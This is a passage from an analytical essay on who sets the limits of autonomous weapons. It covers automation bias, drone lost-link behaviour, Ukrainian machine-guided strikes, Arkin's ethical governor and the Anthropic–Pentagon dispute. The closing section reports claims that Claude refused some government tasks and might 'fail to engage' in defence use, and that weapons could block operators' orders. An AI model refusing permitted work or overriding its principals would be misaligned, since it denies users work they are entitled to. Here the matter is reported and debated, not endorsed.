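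Both kinds of automation reduced the pilots' errors in following the course. But pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they still released the weapon than when the computer did everything, even though full automation left them less to do. Having a decision to make may have kept them alert. Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of the final release because it improves performance. The result does not show that they would have caught a misidentified target. Full automation also differs somewhat from giving the operator a veto, which still leaves them something to do.

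Approval and veto differ most when the operator does nothing. Suppose a computer labels 100 objects as missiles, of which 90 are missiles and 10 are friendly aircraft. The operator fails to respond in time to a fifth of each group and judges the rest correctly. If each shot needs approval, 18 missiles get through and no aircraft is lost. If the weapon fires unless vetoed, it attacks every missile and two of the aircraft. A commander who expects a saturation attack may reasonably prefer the veto, while one with many friendly jets returning should prefer approval. Because the better mode depends on the air traffic, the user, rather than the designer, should choose it.

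### Trusting the computer too much, or too little

The example assumes that operators who respond in time also judge correctly. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough checking, makes this doubtful. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2004 that people stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure makes this worse. The bias can lead them to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the computer did not report it.

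Suppose the operator in the example accepts half of the wrong labels. The approval rule now leads to the loss of four friendly aircraft, and the veto rule to the loss of six. Approval is still safer for the aircraft, but most of the losses under either rule now come from the operator agreeing with the computer, and changing the mode cannot prevent those losses.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias by having them identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The size and range of the sample make this stronger evidence about people in general than an experiment with a dozen gamers, but it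 is weaker evidence about soldiers because the participants were answering a survey and were not in combat.

People can also give a computer too little weight. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, participants had to decide whether a signal was present, either alone or with an aid that was right 60, 85 or 96 per cent of the time. The two more accurate aids improved participants' performance, but by much less than they could have. Participants tended to underuse all three aids, which was nearly the best strategy with the least accurate one but inefficient with the most accurate.

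The usual advice to be sceptical of the machine helps only when the operator has some independent way to tell which of its answers are wrong, such as a working IFF receiver or a link to the wider air picture. Suppose a computer classifies 1,000 objects as friendly or hostile and gets 40 wrong. An operator with no other information who overrules it 100 times at random will, on average, correct 4 errors and add 96, raising the total number of errors from 40 to 132.

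### Training and long watches

Armed forces can object that most of these participants were amateurs and that proper training would solve the problem. The evidence partly supports this. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis let people practise with failing automation beforehand, although earlier research had found that such practice changes how people use automation. The nuclear operators who showed no trade-off were experts, as one would expect if training helps. Hawley's proposal to give Patriot crews hard cases instead of drills fits this evidence too.

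But expertise does not reliably prevent over-reliance on automation. The three experiments in the meta-analysis that used experts did not differ noticeably from the rest. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey found over-reliance in both novices and experts. They concluded that simple practice did not remove complacency and that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. This need not contradict the studies of practice with failures, because telling people to be careful is different from letting them experience a machine that gives wrong answers without indicating any uncertainty.

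Long periods of watching are a separate problem. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying why radar operators missed submarines, asked people to watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. The task was easy to learn, but people missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A missile defence crew may wait weeks for an attack, and an operator who knows exactly what a false track looks like can still miss one if their attention has drifted.

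Shorter watches are an obvious remedy, although they require more crews. Designers can also plan for inattention. Methnani and colleagues warn that a system can fail badly in high-risk situations if it depends on a person taking over immediately, and that designers must allow for no response at all. They consider it sometimes desirable for the machine to take control when the person is unresponsive or under extreme stress. That is sensible for a car drifting out of its lane, but it would give a weapon more authority to fire just when nobody is checking its decisions, so a commander should have to choose that response explicitly before the watch begins.

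## What operators set on armed drones and loitering munitions

Unlike missile defence crews, who must respond when someone else attacks, armed drone operators usually choose the time and place of an attack and can often call it off without endangering themselves. They can therefore leave more decisions until late in the engagement, as long as the radio link to the drone works. If the link fails, the drone can only follow instructions it already has.

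| Weapon | Fixed by the designer | Set before launch | Decided in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Sensors, autopilot, available lost-link behaviours | Route, area, choice of lost-link behaviour | Where to look, whether to attack or abort |
| Fire-and-forget munition | Seeker and recognised target types | The target or group of targets | Nothing after release |
| Harpy | Radar seeker, rule for breaking off an attack | Route, search area, radar frequencies | Nothing, when used without a data link |
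| Harop | Camera, tracking software | Route and search area | Flight path, target, attack, abort |
| Drone with machine-guided final approach | Tracking software | Route, choice of lost-link behaviour | The target, then small corrections while the link lasts |

### Remotely piloted drones

The American MQ-9 Reaper is a reusable aircraft that carries missiles. Before take-off, its users plan the route and what it does if it loses its control link, but its crew decides almost everything about an attack during the flight, from where to point the camera to whether to fire. Because the crew is on the ground, it can keep watching a suspicious vehicle instead of shooting early to protect itself.

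Operators also make most choices during the mission when they use the small first-person-view (FPV) drones that Ukraine and Russia fly in huge numbers. A pilot steers by the drone's live camera feed and usually flies the drone into the target. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts three to six people for one such strike. They include the pilot, someone who watches for jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

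Front-line operators interviewed for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) said that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed in only 10 to 15 per cent of missions. Even highly skilled pilots succeed in only 30 to 50 per cent. One cause is a signal delay of two or three seconds. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves 22 metres in two seconds, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has already left.

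### Fire-and-forget munitions

A fire-and-forget munition avoids this problem because it steers itself after release. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes the CBU-105, which American aircraft dropped in Iraq in 2003. It flies to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads, each with laser and infrared sensors that search for an armoured vehicle. The designers fixed what the sensors recognise, and the user chooses which group to attack.

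Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, argues that this choice is all the human judgement the attack needs. The warheads strike within seconds of their release, so approving each one would take 40 operators. His argument is convincing when the group is compact and the user has good, recent information about it. A single CBU-105 covers an area of about 460 by 150 metres, which may contain only a column of tanks.

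The argument becomes weaker as the search area grows. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that it could fire at the estimated position of a ship. If the ship was not there, the missile searched everywhere the ship could have gone since the launch. A ship sailing at 50 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 25 kilometres after half an hour, an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres. After an hour the area is four times as large and more likely to contain somebody else's ship. The Navy never used this missile in combat.

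The Pentagon decided against a similar weapon for use on land. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was supposed to find hidden missile launchers by searching about 160 square kilometres, more than 2,000 times the area a CBU-105 covers. It would have attacked anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but Work says defence leaders worried about unintended attacks, especially if the search area or search time increased. A data link would have let an operator check each target, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to jam.

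### Harpy and Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy, a loitering munition, in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air defence radars (Bode and Watts, 2023, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*). Before launch, the user sets its route, the area it will circle and the radar frequencies it will search for. It can stay in the air for nine hours. When it detects a matching signal, it can dive on the radar without human approval. If the radar goes silent, it can break off the attack and return to circling.

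This rule for aborting does not protect bystanders, because it responds only to the radar's signal and the Harpy has no camera that could show, for example, a bus parked beside the antenna. In effect, only the radar's crew can call off the attack, by switching the radar off.

The later Harop has a camera and a two-way link to its operator, who can redirect it in flight, inspect a possible target on video, approve the attack, and break off the dive. After breaking off a dive, the same Harop can try again.

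Suppose a commander launches a Harpy and a Harop at eight in the morning, after checking that the only radar in the area on the chosen frequencies belongs to an enemy battery. At four in the afternoon, a small harbour switches on a radar that uses the same frequencies. The Harpy will attack it, even though the commander's check is eight hours old. The Harop's operator can look at the harbour and hold off, but only if the video makes it clear what the radar is for. A shorter time limit or a smaller area would make the Harpy safer, but would give it less chance of finding a radar that its crew switches on only briefly.

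IAI calls the Harpy "fully autonomous" (IAI's *HARPY* (2025)) and promotes the Harop's human control as a way to avoid collateral damage (IAI's *HAROP* (2025)). In both brochures, IAI claims unmatched success in combat but gives no figures. Bode and Watts could not verify which modes armed forces use. The difference between the two weapons has narrowed. IAI developed a data link for the Harpy in the early 2000s, and its newer Mini Harpy combines radar homing with a camera. According to an IAI statement in Janes, operators can stop a Mini Harpy's attack at any stage.

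Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that makers advertise most of them as needing an operator's approval to attack. They quote officials at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". If so, a software update or a change of orders could remove the need for approval, so it may be less of a safeguard than it seems. The US Army's instruction against using Patriot's automatic mode was similarly easy to change.

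### When the radio link fails

Any remotely piloted drone needs a lost-link behaviour, which is what it does when its radio connection to the operator fails. Hills can block the signal, and an enemy can drown it out by transmitting on the same frequency. The drone then flies a preprogrammed procedure, which, as Laskey notes in a study at George Mason University, differs by manufacturer and operator. There are four basic options:

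- Return. The drone flies home, which saves it for another mission and prevents an attack that nobody is watching. It may also lead the enemy to the people who launched it.
- Wait. The drone circles or hovers while the operator tries to restore the link, but it uses up fuel or battery power.
- Continue. The drone carries on with its route or its attack, which may take it out of the jammed area.
- Self-destruct. The drone crashes or blows itself up, so the enemy cannot capture it intact, but the wreckage has to land somewhere.

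A drone's price affects whether users try to recover it. Bode and Watts give an estimate of $32 million for some versions of the Reaper, compared with perhaps $50,000 for a small Switchblade. Users have much more reason to bring a Reaper home than to save a Switchblade, which destroys itself in an attack anyway.

In peacetime, regulators want drones to behave predictably when they lose their control link. An American air traffic rule reproduced in Point Sixty-Five's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* calls for the route, altitudes and orbit points the drone will use, and for places where it can end its flight if recovery is impossible. A US Navy training text, *System Considerations*, requires a means of automatic recovery and says that a drone without backup systems may need a separate device to end the flight. In war, predictability is also a weakness, because an enemy can stop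 an attack with a jammer if every drone turns back when it loses its signal.

Civilian drone manuals show that either the operator or the designer can decide what a drone does when it loses its control link. The operator of a survey drone sold by Topcon must pick one of three procedures each time the drone is switched on, because the right one depends on the flight. DroneUp's *Loss of RPIC Control Station Link* describes a delivery drone whose designers fixed the rule but made it depend on the stage of the flight. The drone continues home if it is already returning, but if it is on its way out, it waits above the delivery point until its battery runs low.

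A rule that depends on the stage of the mission would also suit armed drones. A drone that loses its link before an operator has chosen a target can wait or go home. Once the operator has chosen one, the case for continuing is much stronger, because the attack carries out a decision a person has already made. The designer would have to program these stages, and the commander could then choose the drone's behaviour for each.

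Users also need to set how long the control link must be down before the drone reacts. DroneUp's checklist gives its operator 45 seconds to restore the link before ordering the drone home over another network. An armed drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover 1.25 kilometres in that time. A shorter delay would limit unsupervised flight, but the drone would turn back more often for brief losses of signal.

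ARI considers lost communications the strongest case for autonomous weapons and also the situation in which they are most dangerous, since nobody can stop them. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that can either return home or fly on through the jamming until its satellite navigation works again. A drone that flies on need not be allowed to attack until its operator is back in contact.

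Protecting the link between pilot and drone is an alternative to writing more rules for the drone. A drone pilot interviewed by Euromaidan Press expects wider use of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The pilot can keep making decisions until impact, but the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches.

### Machine-guided final approach in Ukraine

Russian forces often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres. A pilot can therefore lose the picture just before impact. Ukrainian firms responded with software that completes the final approach by itself. CSIS describes how a pilot uses one widely adopted system, the VGI-9:

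1. Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN to enable the targeting function, so that a captured drone is less useful to the enemy.
2. The pilot flies the drone by hand. If jamming begins on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through it.
3. Near the target, the pilot looks for something to attack, confirms it on the video and locks on.
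4. The software steers the drone to the selected point. The pilot can make small corrections if the link still works.

People in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies told CSIS that guidance of this kind raises the success rate from about 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. An increase from 15 to 75 per cent would cut the average number of drones needed for each hit from almost seven to between one and two. These figures are estimates from interviews, some of them with firms that sell the equipment, but even a much smaller improvement would save many drones.

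Some pilots are less impressed with AI targeting. The one who expects more fibre-optic drones called the version his unit had tested "raw, unfinished tech" and said it had trouble with vehicles on uneven ground. CSIS, drawing on manufacturers, says the VGI-9 can hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. Both could be right, since vehicles are easier to target on a smooth road than in a ploughed field, and the software changes quickly. In The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, another pilot says he could not have hit what appeared to be a tank about 20 kilometres away without machine guidance.

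The technology has spread fast. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with such software, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it made that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that Ukraine's armed forces wanted the software on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025, or about a million. ISW was more sceptical about how far both sides had come in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025). By 2026, according to Trench Art, machine guidance had spread from FPV drones to longer-range fixed-wing drones.

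A person normally still chooses the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says this is true of all the systems on the battlefield in August 2026, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. But under jamming, locking onto the target is also the operator's last decision, and better software makes that decision come earlier. CSIS reports that the distance at which drones can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone flies 300 metres in 11 seconds, 1 kilometre in 36 seconds and 2 kilometres in 72 seconds. In 36 seconds, someone can walk 50 metres, far enough to come out of a house and reach a targeted vehicle.

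Pilots should therefore lock on as late as the jamming allows. If a jammer reaches 300 metres, locking on at 400 metres leaves the pilot without control for about 14 seconds. If designers provided the setting, a commander could limit the lock distance for each mission, with a shorter limit in a village than in open fields.

In some attacks, software makes even the final choice of target. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks to sites near Russian air bases and attacked the aircraft parked there. Ukraine says some of the drones lost their signal, continued along planned routes, and set off their warheads automatically when they detected targets, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. These drones worked more like the Harpy than the VGI-9, because people had chosen the place and the kind of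 target beforehand. Few settings suit this better than an air base, where a large military aircraft is very probably a proper target.

Long-range drones depend most on advance planning. CSIS found that their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid Russian air defences, and one operator receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission. In that account, the operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that has attacked Russian oil refineries, still flew most of the final approach by hand. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* prefers that an operator bring the drone to the target area first. He warns that an error during 200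 kilometres of autonomous flight could make the drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

Training to use machine guidance takes between half an hour and a day. Such quick training is a great advantage for an army short of pilots, but it may only teach them how to lock on. Hawley found with Patriot that automation often requires more expertise, and drone pilots likewise need to know when the software is likely to lose a target or pick the wrong one.

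### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, to fly alongside its fighters. The jets are supposed to work out how to carry out a task on their own. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes what this is like for the person in charge. Search is an Air Force test pilot and was the first in the service to operate one of these aircraft, the YFQ-42A.

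On its first live flight in one of these aircraft, the shared control software only had to hold a given height and speed inside an area on the map. The aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered it onto a heading the team had planned. With an older drone, he would have known that an unexpected turn was a fault. The new software, which he calls an agent, is supposed to find solutions its operator has not thought of, so an unexpected turn may be a good one.

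Search therefore recommends that the Air Force train operators to supervise agents, with a manual that covers every aircraft using the same software. The manual would rate each task by how hard it is for the agent, which may have little to do with how hard it is for a pilot. It would also give the probability of failure under different conditions and account for how much attention the operator can spare. According to Search, someone landing a drone with a joystick can handle one, while someone managing patrols in fixed areas might handle hundreds. A fighter pilot chasing an enemy may be able to send a command only once every five minutes. At 900 kilometres an hour, the uncrewed aircraft would fly 75 kilometres between commands, so the limits its users set beforehand would have to hold over that distance.

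Better training is clearly worthwhile, but how much surprise an operator should tolerate depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If an agent makes 95 unexpected manoeuvres that are improvements and 5 that are faults, and the operator cannot tell them apart, stopping all of them is the better policy when a fault does more than 19 times as much harm as an improvement does good. A fault is unlikely to be that harmful on an empty patrol route, but quite likely to be close to another aircraft. Search gives no such figures for the American programme. He expects that agents may eventually handle whole flights, except for choosing targets and using weapons.

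Hurley (2026), in *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies*, focuses more on who should control which settings. Hurley, an F-15 pilot, would let operational planners decide whether an uncrewed aircraft may change its arrival time over a target, how much risk it may take, and when it may use its radar or radio. These choices can affect other units. The operator would control purely tactical matters. The uncrewed aircraft could supply sensor data to help identify another aircraft, but only a person could declare that other aircraft hostile or give permission to fire.

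Under this scheme, a setting can restrict the operator as well as the machine. If the planners have fixed the arrival time, the aircraft should reject the operator's order to change it. This protects other units that rely on the timing, but it could also stop the operator from reacting to something the planners did not foresee. The planners would need to ensure that the operator can contact someone able to lift the restriction.

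Air Force officials described plans in a 2024 report to Congress to do the training for these aircraft virtually. Hurley objects to this too, arguing that simulators cannot reproduce the full variety of real flight and that people need to practise with the exact authority they will have in combat.

### The software that coordinates many drones

The limits on a single drone may matter less if another program chooses its target. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone and coordinates them through Delta, a battle management system that began in 2016 as a volunteer-made digital map. Delta now combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors, analyses video with AI, and helps keep friendly drones out of each other's way.

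CSIS argues that autonomy exists at two levels, in each aircraft and in the software that coordinates them, and that both should count as part of the weapon. The official American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether a system can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A coordinating program could do this even if every drone it commanded was very simple. It might identify a vehicle in one drone's video, assign the attack to another drone, and send that drone the coordinates. An inspector who examined only the second drone would see that it flies to the coordinates it receives, but would miss the software that selected the target.

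This is a good reason to put settings in the coordinating software too. A commander could mark a hospital once and keep every connected drone away from it. But if the commander marked the wrong place, the hospital would be unprotected from all of them. Each drone should therefore also have its own limits, such as a boundary it cannot cross.

CSIS's proposed definition may be too broad, since it would cover any software agent in the armed forces "whose actions can lead to a kill". A program that schedules ammunition deliveries might qualify. A more useful test would be whether the software picks the target or only supplies information to a person who does. CSIS is also inconsistent about how autonomous drones have become. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything on its own, and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous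 systems.

### Swarms and speed

Drone operators have more choice than missile defence crews mainly because holding fire is usually less dangerous for them. If a Harop operator has doubts, the munition can circle for another hour, and the worst result may be a missed opportunity. A ship's captain with 12 seconds to decide about a missile may lose the ship by waiting. Designers can therefore make caution the default for most drones, although soldiers under fire who are waiting for a drone's help may be harmed by the delay.

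Much of this advantage disappears when one operator controls many drones. Bode and Watts cite a claim by the Polish manufacturer WB Group that one person can control ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. The Turkish firm STM says its Kargu-2 can operate in a swarm of up to 20. Many drones advertised as swarms are remotely controlled or follow preprogrammed routes. In 2025, CSIS found only small experiments in Ukraine with true swarms, in which drones would coordinate among themselves. Even without such coordination, if ten munitions find targets within the same minute, the operator has six seconds for each.

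The attacker can avoid this by spacing the drones a minute apart. The operator then has a minute for each target, but so do the defenders, and attackers often send ten drones at once in order to overwhelm them. Commanders who want a saturation attack have to make more of the decisions before launch, for example by assigning each drone a particular target.

Drones that defend against other drones have the least time to act. Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, roughly 170 a day. Ukraine has been using interceptor drones flown by human pilots against them, and Varenikova (2026) reports in the New York Times that AI has guided the interceptor's final approach in dozens of strikes since November 2025.

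The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS about plans for sentry drones that would watch the sky in front of a trench, take off when they detected an enemy FPV drone, and ram it or explode beside it. Soldiers would have too little time to approve each launch, so they would have to set the guarded zone in advance, as a ship's crew does with the Phalanx. They would also need to suspend the zone whenever their own drones flew back over the trench.

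## Limits built in so that operators cannot remove them

Unlike the zone that sentry drones guard, some limits exist to stop attacks that operators have ordered, so they work only if operators cannot suspend them. The steel stops on the gate gun are a simple example. Such stops cannot keep a drone from bombing a hospital, because the drone has to be free to fly and aim anywhere, so a designer has to put a check in the software between the decision to attack and the release of the weapon.

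### The ethical governor

In the late 2000s the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype of such a check with US Army funding. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. Other software in the robot proposes an attack, and the governor allows or blocks it in five steps:

1. Collect the facts. The program turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
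2. Check the identification. The robot must be certain enough of what the target is, by a threshold set before the mission.
3. Check the prohibitions. Each is a logical formula taken from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, and a single match blocks the attack.
4. Check for an obligation. The mission's rules must require the attack, for example because they order the robot to engage enemy convoys. Mere permission is not enough.
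5. Limit the damage. The program compares weapons and release points, looks for the least harmful combination, and blocks the attack if the expected harm is still too great for a target of that importance.

The designers keep the laws of war in a permanent store that nobody can change without a two-person procedure. Users load the rules of engagement separately for each mission.

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. When the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries counted as cultural property. In another test, a convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, although the bomb might have killed people in the taxi.

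A prohibition protected the hospital, but only the damage limit in step 5 protected the apartments, and that limit depended on how important someone had rated the target. The team used a rating of 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. At 1, their table allowed no collateral damage, so the governor would have refused to endanger the taxi. At 5, it allowed high collateral damage, so the apartments would no longer have been guaranteed protection. A commander could therefore change the result a great deal by choosing a different rating, without removing any limit.

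The governor also depends on accurate identification, which its designers assumed would become possible. A governor would not have stopped the Patriot battery from shooting down the Tornado in 2003, because the computer had classified the aircraft as a hostile missile and the governor's prohibitions do not cover hostile missiles.

### Two keys to fire, one to stop

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a companion program called the responsibility advisor, which makes operators accept responsibility before a mission. The operator first enters their name, military number and date of last training, and the program verifies these details. The operator then picks a mission that a superior has already approved, reads each obligation to use force in plain language, and ticks a box to accept it. The program then shows any prohibitions that have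 changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to take responsibility for the mission.

In a feasibility test, an experimenter posing as a new user tried two missions based on real events, and the program displayed the right rules both times. The test did not show whether reading and ticking the rules would make anyone more careful. The 20-second reviews of Lavender's target lists suggest that approval can easily become routine.

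The advisor also handles overrides. One operator can stop an attack immediately without giving a reason, but firing despite a prohibition requires two people to enter codes, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The operator must read and tick off every rule the attack would break, and the program reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues took the idea of allowing such overrides from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who allows leaders to override the laws of war only in the face of imminent catastrophe. The researchers do not generally recommend these overrides, and say it may be wise to leave them out so that the machine can err only by not firing.

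Their design could be dangerous because it combines both overrides in a single logical operation that reverses whatever the governor has decided. If a designer built this as one switch that stays on, an operator might use it to stop a permitted attack. If a bus arrived a minute later and the governor withdrew its permission, the switch would reverse that refusal and the weapon could fire. Separate controls for stopping and firing would remove this danger, which resembles the one Patriot crews faced with their launchers on standby.

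Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use his design.

### A narrower refusal

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think a machine that reasons about proportionality and rules of engagement could go wrong in too many ways. They propose "minimally just" AI instead. People would choose the target as they do now, but the weapon would abort if it recognised one of a few things that nobody may attack, such as a red cross, a protected site or a person surrendering. The designers would hard-code this list as a mandatory ethics setting, a moral choice that users cannot change.

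An invented example shows the appeal of such limits. An air force plans 1,000 strikes, 5 of which would hit protected sites by mistake. The software recognises 90 per cent of protected sites and wrongly aborts 1 per cent of the other attacks. It would prevent four or five of the mistakes, but it would also stop about ten lawful attacks, which the air force would have to repeat. Crews who relied on the software might check their targets less carefully, but they would have to make ten times as many mistakes, 50 instead of 5, before the strikes hit as many protected sites as they would without it.

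An enemy could exploit the refusal by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. With false symbols on 200 of the targets, the same software would abort about 180 lawful attacks. Galliott and Scholz answer that misusing the symbol this way is a crime, and that armed forces could expose it by checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. They also want the weapon to react only to protected objects that the attack's planners did not expect. If the planners have established that a symbol is false, the attack can go ahead, and the weapon keeps a log.

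That answer deals with the deception but weakens the limit. Planners who wanted to bomb a real hospital could presumably list its red cross as expected. The log might help convict them later, but the weapon would not stop them. Minimally just AI therefore protects people much better against mistakes than against deliberate crimes.

The software may also fail to recognise a real symbol, as a neural network did when researchers showed it altered stop signs. Galliott and Scholz reply that the researchers had cropped the signs from the pictures by hand, and that another team found no errors when the software had to find the signs itself. They accept that this needs more research, and propose publishing the code and images so that anyone can test them. A better reply is that today's weapons do not check for a red cross at all, so a weapon that misses one does no more harm than they do.

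It is less certain that anyone would buy such a weapon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* argues that armies want machines that extend their will, and that those planning to break the law will not want machines that obey it. This objection is strong against a machine that judges its commander's orders, but weaker against one that refuses only in a few narrow cases, because most armies do not want to bomb a hospital by accident.

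### A gun whose buyers wanted limits

Some buyers have asked for more restraint than the manufacturer offered. The Super aEgis II is a gun turret that the South Korean firm DoDAAM first showed in 2010. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* says it can detect and fire at people by itself up to 3 kilometres away. According to BBC Future's *Killer robots soldiers that never sleep* (2015), the firm tested it in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, where friends and enemies are unlikely to mix.

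Jungsuk Park, a senior research engineer at DoDAAM, says in the same article that the original version had an "auto-firing system", but that all the firm's customers asked for safeguards because they feared the gun might make a mistake. The gun reportedly now needs a person's approval to fire. The two descriptions are compatible if one covers what the gun can do and the other covers what the firm sells.

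This account comes from the manufacturer, which benefits from appearing careful, but it is plausible because an army that puts a gun near its own soldiers has good reason to fear mistakes. Park also says the change posed no technical problem. If so, the firm could probably also leave the safeguard out for a customer who preferred that.

### Limits that suppliers keep

Some firms continue to restrict a product after selling it. A geographic limit, or geofence, prevents a drone from flying in forbidden areas by comparing its position with a stored map. The Chinese manufacturer DJI long used geofences to keep its civilian drones away from airports. In January 2025 a software update replaced most of the blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, which moved the decision from DJI to the pilot.

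A supplier could use the same method to geofence an exported armed drone within the buyer's borders. But jamming can corrupt the drone's estimate of its position, and the geofence would also protect enemy artillery firing from just across the border.

Suppliers can also sell less capable versions. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres, much shorter than that of the version its own forces use and just under the 300-kilometre threshold in an international agreement on missile exports. How long such a limit lasts depends on how the supplier builds it, because a buyer may find and change a line of software but would have to redesign a missile to give it a larger motor.

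Terms of use are the weakest kind of supplier limit because they depend on the customer keeping a promise. Even so, the largest dispute so far over who may restrict a military AI system is mainly about such terms.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the defence department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

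Anthropic's chief executive explained why on 26 February 2026, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that current AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He said the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve the systems' reliability. He acknowledged that the department makes military decisions and may choose another supplier.

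The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access" to the company's models for every lawful purpose, and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation that excludes a supplier from sensitive defence systems. In a memo supporting this decision, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation.

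Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that its leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms. Still, a crew with 12 seconds to decide about a missile would not have time to call for an exception.

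Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. By then, neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that a defence system relying on Claude might therefore "fail to engage".

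These findings concern different stages. A supplier with no access to a model after delivery can still train it beforehand to refuse certain tasks, and it will keep refusing them until somebody replaces it. The majority cited tasks that Claude refused for government users. One such case in the California record involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version. The department also tests each model before use, which should reveal an obvious refusal but may miss one that appears only in unusual circumstances.

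The courts also applied different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California court read its statute as requiring a hostile motive, while the Washington judges read theirs as covering any reasonable concern about reliability. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and had not been thinking of an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

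On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

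### The June 2026 rule on suppliers

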